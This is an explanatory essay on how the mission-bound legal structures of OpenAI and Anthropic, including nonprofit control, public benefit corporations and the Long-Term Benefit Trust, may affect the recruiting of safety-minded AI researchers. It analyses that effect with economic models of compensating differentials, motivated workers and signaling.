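# Mission-bound corporate structures as a way to recruit safety-minded AI researchers

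## What are mission-bound structures, and whom might they attract?

A mission-bound structure is a legal arrangement that limits how far a business may put profit ahead of a stated purpose. OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop the ChatGPT and Claude AI systems, both have one. OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity, and a charity still controls its business. Anthropic is a for-profit company, but a trust whose members have no financial stake in it can choose most of its directors. The two companies' stated purposes are similar. OpenAI's is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Anthropic's is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term benefit.

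People usually ask whether these structures would restrain the companies when safety and revenue conflict, but the structures may also have influenced who went to work there. Some researchers care about how advanced AI turns out as well as what they earn, and they could prefer an employer that has made a legally binding commitment to one that has only published good intentions. How strongly they prefer it would depend on what the commitment covers, which differs between the two companies and has changed over time.

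### Who chooses the directors, and who can hold them to the mission

In an ordinary company, the stockholders elect the directors, can remove them, and are the only people who can sue them for failing in their duties. Directors also often receive part of their pay in stock. Anthropic described this default when it announced its trust, and concluded that all the key mechanisms push directors to put stockholders' financial interests first.

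A nonprofit has no stockholders. Its directors commonly choose their own successors, as a hospital's board does, and they owe their duty to the charitable purpose and so to the public the charity serves. Members of the public cannot vote the directors out, but the state attorney general can take them to court. For OpenAI, this means the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where its charitable assets are. Not for Private Gain (2025), a group of legal experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees, set out these duties in an open letter to both officials. The group was campaigning against a restructuring, but its description of OpenAI's earlier structure draws mostly on the company's documents and statements by its leaders.

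Nonprofit status limits funding and pay, because a nonprofit cannot sell shares to investors or give them to staff. OpenAI raised $130.5 million from donors, and by 2019 its leaders had decided they needed far more than donations would bring in.

OpenAI's answer was a capped-profit subsidiary, in which investors and employees could hold stakes that paid out up to a limit, with everything above the limit going to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, so the same directors were in charge under the same duty, which the same attorneys general could enforce. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and only directors without one could vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Investors and employees signed agreements that the company's obligation to the OpenAI Charter, its published statement of principles, came before their returns.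 A researcher with equity had therefore accepted in writing that the board might make that equity worthless. The Charter also committed OpenAI to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to building AGI first.

On paper this is the most demanding of the forms that allowed outside investment, but the board's authority proved weaker than its legal powers suggested. In November 2023 the directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned four days later, after pressure from investors and staff, and most of the directors who had removed him left. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and not to concerns about AI safety, so the episode was not a direct test of the mission.

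OpenAI took its present form in October 2025, when its business became a public benefit corporation (PBC). A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' returns against the interests of people the company affects and a stated public benefit. In a plain PBC, this duty is weakly enforced because only stockholders can sue over how the directors strike the balance, and they have little reason to sue for more public benefit. OpenAI's first proposal, in December 2024, was roughly a plain PBC, with the nonprofit reduced to philanthropy. The two attorneys general obtained 20 concessions before they agreed not to object, and the final structure binds the company to its mission much more tightly.

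Under the final terms the nonprofit, now named the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the business, OpenAI Group PBC, and can replace them. On safety and security questions those directors must consider the mission alone. On everything else they balance. A Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation can halt the release of a model even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow it, and the attorneys general can act if the Foundation's directors neglect these powers. Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) judged this a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan and a significant downgrade from the control the nonprofit had before. Two features worried the group in particular:

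- Stockholders can also dismiss directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.
- The Foundation and the business have almost the same directors. At the outset only one Foundation director, the safety committee's chair Zico Kolter, did not also sit on the company's board. A second, Paul Christiano, joined in September 2026.

The restructure also removed the limits on returns. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reported that investors, employees and the Foundation all now hold regular equity that grows with the company. The Foundation's share at closing was 26%.

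Anthropic is also a PBC, but its leaders thought that form insufficient, largely because it lets directors weigh the public interest without making them accountable to anyone for doing so. They added the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which carries no economic rights but lets the trustees elect and remove four of the seven directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, describes another special share that gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the vote on general stockholder matters. That vote normally decides the other three board seats, so people who buy Anthropic stock on the market cannot outvote the founders. Other employees receive their own voting shares, which apply to only a few matters.

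Anthropic's board picked the first trustees. Since then the trustees have elected their successors for one-year terms, after consulting the company. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who worked on the trust's legal design as Anthropic's outside counsel, explain it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Most trusts serve named beneficiaries, but this one is a "purpose trust", and its purpose is the same as the company's. The company can enforce the trust, and so can groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. The lawyers' account mentions no public official with a role like that of the attorneys general at OpenAI. This seems to be the largest legal difference between the two companies, since an outsider with no money at stake can go to court for OpenAI's mission, while Anthropic's depends on the trustees and the people who chose them.

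The trust's powers are also narrower than control of a board majority might suggest. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) pointed out from the filing that the trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. They choose directors, give advice, and receive notice of certain major actions. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 post on the web forum LessWrong, raised doubts about how much the trust could do, though it also relayed a statement that Amazon and Google, two large investors, own no voting shares and would not count toward such a supermajority. The trust agreement was still private in early October 2026, so outsiders could not easily determine how much power the trust has.

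In practice, the trust also held its majority only briefly. Its appointees first outnumbered the other directors in April 2026. One resigned in May, and the pseudonymous LessWrong writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found the seat still empty on October 7. The vacancy left three directors on each side, with the chief executive breaking ties.

A researcher who cares about safety might also look at who the trustees are. In October 2026 they were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former Federal Reserve chairman and a Harvard physicist, with one seat vacant because its holder had left to become an Anthropic executive (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought the trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and he read the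 filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026).

### Timeline

- **2015:** Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others found OpenAI as a nonprofit.
- **March 2019:** OpenAI creates its capped-profit company under nonprofit control.
- **2021:** Anthropic's first major investment documents provide for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee", the forerunner of the trust.
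- **2023:** Anthropic amends its charter to create Class T stock and names the first trustees. In November OpenAI's board dismisses Altman, who returns within days.
- **December 2024:** OpenAI proposes a PBC without nonprofit control.
- **October 28, 2025:** OpenAI completes its restructuring as a PBC under the OpenAI Foundation.
- **April 14, 2026:** The trust appoints Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Anthropic announces that trust-appointed directors are now a majority.
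- **June 1, 2026:** Anthropic (2026) confidentially submits a draft registration for a share sale.
- **October 26, 2026:** Anthropic files the registration publicly, including the founders' special share.
- **November 19, 2026:** Anthropic's shares begin trading.

### Safety-minded researchers

A safety-minded researcher is one who gives weight to whether advanced AI is developed safely, independently of pay. Job titles are a poor guide. The term includes an engineer who trains large models but would turn down a developer they thought reckless, but not a specialist in safety methods who simply takes the best-paid offer. People inside AI companies also worry about safety. OpenAI has warned on its website that a superintelligent system with the wrong aims could do grievous harm to the world, and Altman and senior colleagues signed a public statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside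 pandemics and nuclear war.

Paul Christiano is an example of a safety-minded researcher, and his career shows how small the field can be. He founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. He was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust, and he now sits on the board of the foundation that controls OpenAI.

Winning over even a few such people could matter to an employer. The most direct evidence is an email that Altman wrote in 2015, before OpenAI existed, which Not for Private Gain quoted in its letter. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" and guessed that it could recruit "many of the top ~50". If only about 50 people could lead such a project, hiring a dozen of them would have considerably changed an employer's prospects.

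There are plausible economic reasons to think so. A model is expensive to train and cheap to copy, so one good idea about training improves every copy in use, and the person who had it becomes more valuable as the number of users grows. Experienced people in a new field are scarce, and employers cannot train more of them quickly. Strong researchers also tend to want strong colleagues, so early hires may attract later ones. But the figure of fifty was one founder's impression of a field much smaller than today's, offered while he was arguing for a project. The figure also doesn't show how many of the fifty were safety-minded. If only a handful were, a structure that appealed to them would have brought the company only a few people, though that could still matter a great deal if they were hard to replace.

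### Three claims about structure and recruiting

That OpenAI told recruits about its nonprofit does not show that researchers joined because of it, or that the founders chose it in order to hire researchers. Each of these claims could be true while the others are false. A founder might adopt a trust only because they worried about future investors, and then find that candidates like it. A recruiter might mention the structure in every conversation to people who had already decided based on salary and colleagues.

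**The company advertised its structure to recruits.** This is the easiest claim to check. The evidence would be job advertisements, careers pages, recruiting emails and talks from the period when candidates were deciding. They would need to mention who controls the board or what happens to profits, because any company can praise its own mission.

**Evidence that the structure influenced recruits** can come from what they said about their decision, especially if they said it when they joined. Statements made years later are weaker evidence, because employees have reason to flatter their own choice and people who left in anger may slant their accounts too. Conduct is better evidence, such as a researcher turning down a higher offer elsewhere, or a change in who joined and who left after the structure changed. But conduct can also mislead, because the structure came with a mission, particular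 colleagues and the chance of valuable equity, and accepting the whole package doesn't show which part mattered. The ideal comparison would be between two employers that differ only in legal form, but no such pair exists.

**The company adopted the structure for that purpose.** This is a claim about the founders' reasons, so the best evidence is what they wrote to each other, their lawyers and their funders before they decided. One example is Altman's 2015 email, in which he proposed that the technology should belong to the world through "some sort of nonprofit" and, in the same sentence, that the people building it should get pay like a startup's if it worked. He was thinking about structure and staff together, but the inducement he named for the staff was money.

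OpenAI's later explanations follow the same pattern. In 2019 it said that capped returns would help it "attract employees with startup-like equity". OpenAI's *Our structure* credits the 2025 change with helping to "attract and retain the talent needed to advance the mission". Both times OpenAI gave hiring as a reason for moving toward ordinary equity, and so for loosening the nonprofit form. That counts against the idea that it designed its restrictions as a recruiting tool, though they may have attracted people anyway.

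Anthropic's published reasons for the trust do not include hiring. The company wrote about harms to people who never deal with it directly, laws that lag behind the technology, and extreme events in which directors would need to think beyond stockholders. Morley and colleagues gave similar motives. The omission is only weak evidence that recruiting played no part, since a company explaining its governance to the public has little reason to mention recruiting even if its founders had discussed it.

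## Why would researchers who share a mission work for less?

Some researchers may accept less money from an employer whose purpose they share, much as other people accept less to work close to home. Economists use the term "compensating wage differential" for the pay difference that leaves a worker indifferent between a job with a valued feature and one without it. The idea goes back to Adam Smith, who observed that wages vary with "the honourableness or dishonourableness of the employment" as well as with how hard and dirty the work is. Unlike a short commute, a shared mission may also benefit the employer by leading people to work harder, because they want the project to succeed.

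### The last person hired sets the pay gap

The economist Sherwin Rosen developed the standard theory, which *The Equilibrium Approach to Labor Markets* (Rosen, 1996) presents as an account of which workers end up in which jobs. *Equalizing wage differentials* (Williams, 2015) explains his simplest version, in which jobs are either clean or dirty. All workers are equally productive, but they differ in how much extra pay they would need to take a dirty job. Firms differ in how much cleaning up would cost them. The extra pay for dirty work, Δw, adjusts until the share of workers who will accept it equals the share of firms that would rather pay it than clean up. In symbols, G(Δw) = 1 − F(Δw), where G(Δw) is the share of workers who need less than Δw and F(Δw) is the share of firms that could clean up for less than Δw per worker.

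In AI research, the job with a mission corresponds to the clean job. Suppose ten equally able researchers can each earn $500,000 at an ordinary laboratory. Ana would give up $200,000 a year to work on a mission she believes in, Ben $100,000 and Carla $50,000. The other seven would give up nothing. A mission-led laboratory, which pursues some purpose besides profit, pays everyone it hires the same. To hire one researcher, it can offer $300,000, which Ana will accept. To hire two, it must pay $400,000, because Ben would turn down anything lower. To hire five, it must include two people who do not care about the mission, so it has to pay the full $500,000 and there is no pay gap.

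At that point Ana, Ben and Carla still care about the mission as much as before, but now they also get a full salary. Ana would stay even if her pay fell by $200,000. Economists call this kind of surplus a rent. The market gap measures only how much the marginal worker, the last person hired, values the mission. Williams points out that the average person who takes a dirty job is likewise far from indifferent, and would keep it through a substantial change in pay.

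The pay gap can also overstate how much the average researcher would give up. With a single opening, the gap is $200,000, although the average among the ten researchers is only $35,000. Terviö (2024), in *Compensating Differentials*, gives the example of night work: when few jobs require it, the people who take them may be the few who quite like it. A young laboratory with a dozen staff might therefore pay well below the market, then lose that discount as it grew, even if its early staff's beliefs did not change.

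In Rosen's model, firms offer a feature that workers value when it costs less than the pay it saves. For a legal restriction on profit, the cost would mostly be investment that the company could not raise or could raise only on worse terms. In *Non-Wage Amenities*, a review of research on the parts of a job other than pay, Mas (2025) distinguishes features that an employer buys separately for each worker, such as health insurance, from features that all workers share, such as safer equipment. A shared feature becomes cheaper per worker as the firm grows, so large firms should offer more of them. Control by a trust or charity is a shared feature. But in the example, growth also brings in people who don't value it, so the total saving falls from $200,000 with one or two hires to $150,000 with three and nothing with four or more.

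The larger laboratory would still have first choice of the researchers who care about the mission, since Ana, Ben and Carla would all prefer it at equal pay. For an employer that cares more about hiring particular people than about keeping costs low, this may be the bigger benefit, though a comparison of salaries would not show it.

Differences in skill make a discount harder to sustain. Suppose two researchers would each give up $100,000 for the mission, but one can earn $500,000 elsewhere and the other $1.5 million. A laboratory that pays everyone $400,000 gets only the one with the lower offer. In a model Mas works through, workers accept a job if its pay plus the value of its other features at least matches what the market would pay for their skill, so an employer that cuts pay loses its most productive people first. If average skill rises by 1% whenever pay rises by 1%, the employer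 gains nothing by paying workers less than they produce. Mas cites research on one American company that found roughly that relationship. AI laboratories can reduce the problem by negotiating pay individually, but the $100,000 discount would still be a fifth of the smaller offer and only about 7% of the larger one.

Differences in skill also make the differential hard to measure. Skilled people can get both high pay and good conditions, so a simple comparison of jobs may suggest that workers dislike features they value. Williams quotes a 1980 review that found "some clear support for the theory but an uncomfortable number of exceptions", and Lavetti (2023), in *Compensating Wage Differentials in Labor Markets*, describes credibility problems that persisted for decades afterwards. Across the studies that Mas reviews, firms that pay more also tend to offer better conditions, perhaps because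 prosperous firms share some of their profits with staff in both forms. High pay at OpenAI or Anthropic would therefore be poor evidence that their researchers do not care about the mission. Comparing several offers to the same person works better, because the person's skill is the same in each.

### A model of workers who want the project to succeed

In Rosen's model, the valued feature changes what people earn but not how hard they work. Besley and Ghatak's *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005) also accounts for effort. It focuses on schools, hospitals and public services, and describes many of the people who work there as motivated agents, who gain from the success of their employer's mission as well as from pay. Its examples include doctors committed to saving lives and researchers committed to advancing knowledge.

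Besley and Ghatak gave two reasons why someone who shares an organization's mission might work there for less rather than take the best-paid job available and donate the difference. A donor cannot be sure the organization will use the money well, and some people value their own part in the work as well as the result.

The model has one employer, one worker and one project, which either succeeds or fails.

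- The worker chooses an effort level e between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that the project succeeds. Effort costs the worker e²/2, so each further step is harder than the one before.
- The employer gains π if the project succeeds and nothing if it fails. This gain can be money, or the employer's own satisfaction in the mission.
- The worker gains θ from success, apart from any pay. For a worker who cares only about money, θ is zero.
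- The employer pays a fixed wage w whatever happens, and adds a bonus b if the project succeeds.

The employer can see the result but not the effort, so it cannot pay for effort directly. It also cannot fine the worker for failure, because the worker has no savings. Economists call this restriction limited liability, and it sets a minimum for the fixed wage. If the worker had money, the employer could sell the project to the worker for a fee and let the worker keep the whole gain. In the model the worker cannot pay a fee, so any bonus large enough to induce full effort would leave the employer with no gain.

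The worker's expected payoff is e(b + θ) + w − e²/2. A little more effort raises the first term at the rate b + θ and raises the cost at the rate e, so the worker stops where the two are equal:

e = b + θ

Caring about the mission has exactly the same effect on a researcher's effort as a bonus of equal dollar value, but the employer has to pay only for the bonus.

The employer expects (π − b)e − w. Substituting the worker's effort turns this into (π − b)(b + θ) − w, and the slope of that expression with respect to b is π − θ − 2b. The employer does best where the slope is zero:

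b = (π − θ)/2

Effort is then (π + θ)/2, provided the worker cares less about success than the employer does (θ < π) and has no better offer elsewhere. If the worker cares at least as much, the best bonus is zero and the employer relies on the worker's conviction alone.

If π = 0.6 and the fixed wage is zero, a worker with θ = 0 gets a bonus of 0.30 and puts in effort of 0.30. A worker with θ = 0.3 gets a bonus of 0.15 and puts in effort of 0.45. The motivated worker's project succeeds 50% more often for half the bonus. Average pay, which is the bonus times the chance of earning it, falls by a quarter, from 0.09 to about 0.07. The employer's expected gain more than doubles, from 0.09 to about 0.20.

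The motivated worker also gains, with a payoff of about 0.10 after the cost of effort, compared with 0.045 for the worker who cares only about money. In this model, people who share a mission work for less, but the mission is worth more to them than the pay they forgo.

Among organizations with missions, those that pay the smallest bonuses may have the hardest-working staff. Besley and Ghatak explain this by selection. Employers can rely on small bonuses when their staff already share the mission, though any given worker would still try harder for a bigger bonus.

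### Why richer rivals raise pay at mission-led employers

So far the worker has had nowhere better to go. The outside offer, the best pay and conditions a worker could get from another employer, enters the model as a payoff after subtracting the cost of effort, so it is not itself a salary. Because the worker sets e = b + θ, the job is worth (b + θ)²/2 with a zero fixed wage. If the outside offer is worth ū, the employer must make b + θ at least √(2ū). When the offer is good enough to matter, the bonus becomes:

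b = √(2ū) − θ

With an outside offer of 0.18, √(2ū) equals 0.60. The worker who shares the mission now needs a bonus of 0.30, while the worker who cares only about money needs 0.60. Success is worth only 0.6 to the employer, so hiring the second worker would leave it with nothing. The table also includes a lower outside offer of 0.08. "Employer's gain" is what the employer expects to keep after paying the bonus.

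| Outside offer (ū) | Worker's θ | Bonus | Effort | Employer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 0.08 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| 0.08 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 0.18 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.18 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.18 |

A rival's offer of 0.08 raises the bonus only for the worker who doesn't share the mission. The motivated worker's job is already worth 0.10, so the employer doesn't need to respond to the offer. By the time the offer reaches 0.18, the motivated worker's bonus has doubled, though this worker cares about the mission as much as before. The cost of a worker who doesn't share the mission has also risen, from 0.40 to 0.60. A rise in pay at a mission-led laboratory therefore does not show that its staff have stopped caring about the mission.

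The figure of 0.18 is what a worker would get, after subtracting the cost of effort, from an ordinary employer with the same π of 0.6 if competition for staff forced that employer to give up all its profit. The employer would pay a bonus of 0.60 and get effort of 0.60, so average pay would be 0.36 and the cost of effort would be 0.18. The motivated worker at the mission-led employer puts in the same effort for average pay of 0.18, which is half as much.

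Now suppose the value of success to the ordinary employer rises to 0.8. Its workers are then 0.32 better off than if they had no job, so the mission-led employer must raise the motivated worker's bonus from 0.30 to 0.50. This reduces the mission-led employer's own gain from 0.18 to 0.08. If the value of success to the ordinary employer reaches 0.9, the sum of the mission-led employer's 0.6 and the motivated worker's 0.3, the mission-led employer gains nothing. The shared mission therefore lets it compete with an employer that gains up to 1.5 times as much from success.

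As managed care spread and competition increased, American nonprofit hospitals began to tie top managers' pay more closely to financial results. Besley and Ghatak thought this happened because managers had better opportunities at for-profit hospitals. Unemployment would have the opposite effect, since workers with no other offer cannot bid up their pay. AI researchers are in short supply, so they, like the hospital managers, have strong outside offers.

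A second employer with the same mission could eliminate the discount. The model has as many employers with a given mission as workers who share it, so a researcher's best alternative is an ordinary firm. But OpenAI and Anthropic describe similar purposes. If a researcher believed both and each laboratory gained 0.6 from success, the laboratories could bid the bonus up to that full amount. The researcher would put in effort of 0.90 and earn 0.54 on average, well above the 0.36 at an ordinary firm. Someone who cares deeply about the mission would then earn a large premium because they are so productive. Pay is therefore a weak test of a group of researchers' motives unless the comparison also covers what each of them could have earned elsewhere.

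### How workers and employers sort themselves

Safety-minded researchers differ in the missions they care about. Some want a cautious developer to stay at the frontier of AI, and others want one that publishes its research or gives the public more say. In Besley and Ghatak's model, a motivated worker gains more from success under an employer with the same mission than under one with a different mission. A mission match occurs when an employer pursues the purpose a worker values.

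Suppose a researcher's θ is 0.3 with a match and 0.1 without one, and two laboratories have each hired the researcher who prefers the other laboratory. With π still at 0.6 and no strong outside offers, each laboratory pays a bonus of 0.25, gets effort of 0.35 and expects to gain about 0.12. If the researchers swap places, bonuses fall to 0.15, effort rises to 0.45 and each laboratory's expected gain rises to about 0.20. Each researcher's payoff also rises, from about 0.06 to 0.10. Because everyone gains from the swap, the original arrangement would not last if researchers and laboratories could find each other easily. Besley and Ghatak proved more generally that, in their model, an assignment of workers to employers is stable only if every worker has an employer of the same type.

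Workers' moves between firms are broadly consistent with people choosing employers that suit their tastes. Lamadon, Lise and colleagues (2025) found that workers agree on which firms pay the most but disagree on which they would rather work for. Features other than pay accounted for half of the differences in what the same worker could earn at different firms. These results cover jobs as a whole, and a firm's mission is at most one part of a job.

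An employer that cannot tell which candidates share its mission can screen them by making a modest offer. If the outside offer is worth 0.18, a bonus of 0.30 is just enough to attract a motivated researcher. The same bonus is worth only 0.045 to a researcher who cares only about money, so that researcher will go elsewhere. The screening depends on the rival offer, because someone with no other offer would accept the modest bonus whatever they believed.

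Besley and Ghatak found that if some people are highly motivated wherever they work, the most motivated end up with the employers that gain most from success. A researcher excited by advanced AI in general might be motivated in this way, and would then go to the laboratory with the most to gain, whatever its legal form. A mission-bound structure can attract people away from that laboratory only if they care about the particular purpose it protects.

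### A committed staff can resist change

Hiring people who share the mission makes the mission harder to change later. In the model, the employer's gain depends on the sum of π and θ, so a plan that pays well but puts off the staff can leave the employer worse off. Suppose a new product would raise π from 0.6 to 0.7, but researchers dislike it enough that θ falls from 0.3 to 0.15. The sum drops from 0.90 to 0.85, and without strong outside offers, the employer's gain falls from about 0.20 to 0.18. An employer whose workers care only about money would have adopted the product.

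Besley and Ghatak offered this as one reason why public bureaucracies have a reputation for resisting innovation. Motivation and output can also fall when new leaders bring a different purpose, until people who agree with it have replaced enough of the existing staff. Accepting money from outsiders in exchange for a change of mission can have a similar effect. Besley and Ghatak wrote about donors, but an AI company is in much the same position when investors make funding conditional on looser limits on profit. It gains capital but may lose some of its researchers' commitment.

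This could be an advantage for someone worried about AI safety, because staff would make it harder for a company to abandon its promises. But in the model, the staff's idea of the mission need not be the right one. Researchers who joined to publish their work openly might resist keeping dangerous results secret, even if secrecy had become the safer policy. A legal structure that attracted people to one version of a mission could later make it harder to adopt a better one.

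### Where AI laboratories depart from the model

Equity is the most obvious difference from the model. The model ties a worker's bonus to the success of their own project, while the value of company stock depends on the whole business, and so on thousands of decisions, the wider market and sometimes luck. A researcher who accepts a lower salary and a large stock grant may care about the mission or may simply expect the stock to rise, and outsiders can't tell which from the choice alone. Equity can also make staff rich, whereas the reasoning about limited liability assumes they have no wealth.

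Stock can also conflict with the mission. At an AI laboratory, delaying a release might serve safety but reduce the value of everyone's shares, so a bigger financial reward could draw effort away from safety. The model has only one kind of effort and one kind of success, so the bonus and the mission always encourage the same work. It therefore cannot show how a researcher would divide their time between safety and work that raises the value of the shares.

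Large teams also build most advanced AI systems. Suppose ten researchers share a project and its chance of success is the average of their efforts. Extra effort by one of them then raises that chance by only a tenth as much as it would if they worked alone. If each would receive the bonus of 0.15 and values success at 0.3, each would choose an effort of 0.045 instead of 0.45. People who take pride in their own contribution would do more than that, but the mission could still affect effort much less in a team than in the original example. It might affect where people choose to work just as strongly.

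Teamwork also makes it harder to screen for motivation. Besley and Ghatak (2016), in *Markets Incentives and the Evolution of Intrinsic Motivation*, reported that no equilibrium exists in which motivated and unmotivated workers choose different contracts when people work in teams and employers can observe neither motivation nor effort. A laboratory in that position could not rely on pay packages alone to find researchers who share its purpose, and would need interviews, references or past work. Besley and Ghatak (2018), in *Prosocial motivation and incentives*, also emphasized selection, because whom an employer hires matters more when people differ more in motivation.

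Researchers also disagree about what success would mean. In the model, a worker's θ is never below zero, so nobody wants the project to fail. But a safety-minded researcher might regard commercial success at a safety-focused laboratory as a loss because they think more capable AI systems increase the danger. Another might join a laboratory they consider reckless because they could do more good there. Both care about how AI is developed, but neither fits the assumption that people who care about a mission want to work for the employer that professes it.

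Researchers who share a mission could still find much to disagree about in Anthropic's October 2026 filing. As Mowshowitz reads it, the company's core business plan is to "close the loop", or have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. He also thought the filing understated both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A researcher who thinks a careful company must stay at the frontier could find the plan reassuring, while one who thinks self-improving AI is the main danger could see it as a reason to stay away. Their values of θ for the same employer would be very different, so no single pay discount would describe both.

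Finally, everyone in the model can observe everyone else's mission. A recruit to an AI laboratory can't observe its mission directly and has to guess what it will do years later, when safety and revenue may conflict. Besley and Ghatak touch on this problem in a variation where the employer chooses the mission. Suppose the mission is a point on a line, with the employer's ideal at 0 and the researcher's at 0.4, and each person gains less from success the further the mission is from their ideal. The best mission to write into a contract is a compromise at 0.2, halfway between the two ideals, but if a contract can't specify the mission, the employer will choose its own ideal once the researcher has joined.

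Suppose the employer gains 0.6 from success under its ideal mission, and the researcher gains 0.3 under theirs. Under Besley and Ghatak's formula for how these gains shrink as the mission moves away from each ideal, the compromise lowers the employer's gain by 0.02 and raises the researcher's by 0.06. The bonus falls from 0.19 to 0.15, and effort rises from 0.41 to 0.43. The employer ends up about 10% better off than if it had stayed free to pursue its own ideal. Besley and Ghatak suggested that nonprofit status might let an employer commit to such a compromise when an ordinary contract could not, but they left the analysis to later work.

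## Why would a legal structure persuade recruits more than a mission statement?

Any AI company can write that it puts safety before profit. A careless company can write this as easily as a careful one, so a recruit who reads it learns little about which kind of company wrote it. Even the founders may not know yet what they will do when a rival is ahead or money is short.

A recruit's doubt has a price. Suppose a researcher can earn $500,000 a year at an ordinary laboratory, and would give up $400,000 of it to work for an employer that was certain to keep its mission under pressure. Call that yearly value θ, and let q be the researcher's estimate of the chance that the mission will hold. The researcher accepts the job if

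pay + qθ ≥ outside offer

If q is 0.3, the job must pay at least $380,000. If a legal structure raises q to 0.7, $220,000 is enough. The employer saves $160,000 per researcher, or $32 million a year for 200 hires. Alternatively, it could keep pay the same and use the advantage to recruit from rivals. These figures are based on 200 researchers with the same strong preference and no rival that offers the same assurance.

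### Restrictions that cost a careless company more

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, analyzed when a costly act reveals information. He studied employers who cannot tell which applicants are productive, and set aside the reverse problem, that applicants know little about employers. In his example, some workers produce 1 and others produce 2. Each unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5, and does not make anyone more productive. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else.

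A less productive worker ends up with 2 − y* after getting the required education, y*, and 1 without it, so they skip it if y* is above 1. A more productive worker ends up with 2 − y*/2 with it and 1 without it, so they get it if y* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups. If education cost everyone the same, both groups would make the same choice and employers would learn nothing from it.

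For an AI company, the costly act could be a legal restriction on profit. Suppose the mission has a 0.7 chance of holding at a sincere employer and a 0.3 chance at an insincere one, where safety and revenue may happen to agree. The restriction lets recruits tell the two apart if it costs the sincere employer less than $32 million a year and the insincere one more. That is plausible because a sincere employer would have turned down many careless but profitable opportunities anyway, while an insincere one would have taken them all.

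An insincere employer profits by copying the structure if the restriction costs it less than $32 million. Once half of the employers with the structure were insincere, informed recruits would put q at 0.5, and the saving would fall to $80,000 per recruit. A former OpenAI employee later similarly accused the company of using its charter as a smokescreen.

Signaling can also leave honest employers worse off. If nobody had adopted the structure and half of all employers were honest, recruits would put q at 0.5 for every employer. Once recruits treat the structure as a sign of honesty, q rises to 0.7 for an honest employer that adopts it, which is worth $16 million a year, and falls to 0.3 for one that doesn't. An honest employer would therefore pay up to $32 million a year to adopt the structure, but if it pays more than $16 million, it is worse off than if nobody had adopted it. Spence noted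 that his more productive workers could be in the same position.

Spence's model also relies on experience. Employers keep their beliefs about education because each round of hiring confirms them. Recruits to AI companies get much less feedback, because a serious conflict between safety and revenue may come only once in several years, so they could trust a weak structure for a long time. But Spence assumed that job seekers enter the market too rarely to build a reputation, while AI companies recruit constantly and have one to protect. Reputation would be least reliable when a company could gain more by breaking its promise once than from all its later hiring.

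### Giving up the right to take the profit

Education in Spence's example only reveals what kind of worker someone already is, whereas a legal structure can also change what an employer later does. Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) used this in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* to explain why even a selfish founder might start a nonprofit. The people who control a nonprofit cannot pay themselves its profits. They can enjoy a surplus only through better offices, longer vacations or an easier workload, and they value a dollar spent that way less than a dollar in cash.

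In the model, a founder sells a product, collects payment and then chooses the product's quality, which no court can verify. Lowering quality saves money but also hurts the founder, through lost reputation or a bad conscience. Suppose skipping a safety test saves $1 million, and the founder would consider the harm to themselves equal to losing $700,000. An owner who can keep the $1 million skips the test, but a nonprofit founder, who can take the savings only as perks worth 50 cents on the dollar, would gain just $500,000 and therefore runs it. Customers foresee this and pay a nonprofit more.

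Glaeser and Shleifer extended the reasoning to employees, who may put more into skills that are useful only to one employer if that employer has less to gain by cutting their pay later. AI researchers hardly need that protection, since rivals compete for them. But Glaeser and Shleifer also thought nonprofit status might be essential where, as with donations, the giver cannot take the contribution back. Like donors, researchers who quit cannot withdraw their work from a model the company has already trained, though they can take their skills elsewhere.

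A legal structure that binds the company to its mission protects recruits even when an insincere founder copies it, because the founder then has to keep to the mission. An insincere founder harms recruits by copying a structure that binds only weakly or temporarily.

The more profit a founder expects, the more they sacrifice by choosing nonprofit status. If perks are worth half as much as cash, that choice costs a founder $5 million a year in a business that earns $10 million, and $5 billion in one that earns $10 billion. Glaeser and Shleifer concluded that very profitable firms are unlikely to be nonprofits. OpenAI chose to be a nonprofit in 2015, when it had nothing to sell, and loosened that structure in 2019 and 2025 as it sought more capital. A founder sacrifices less when profits look remote, so choosing nonprofit status was probably a weaker signal in 2015 than it would be today.

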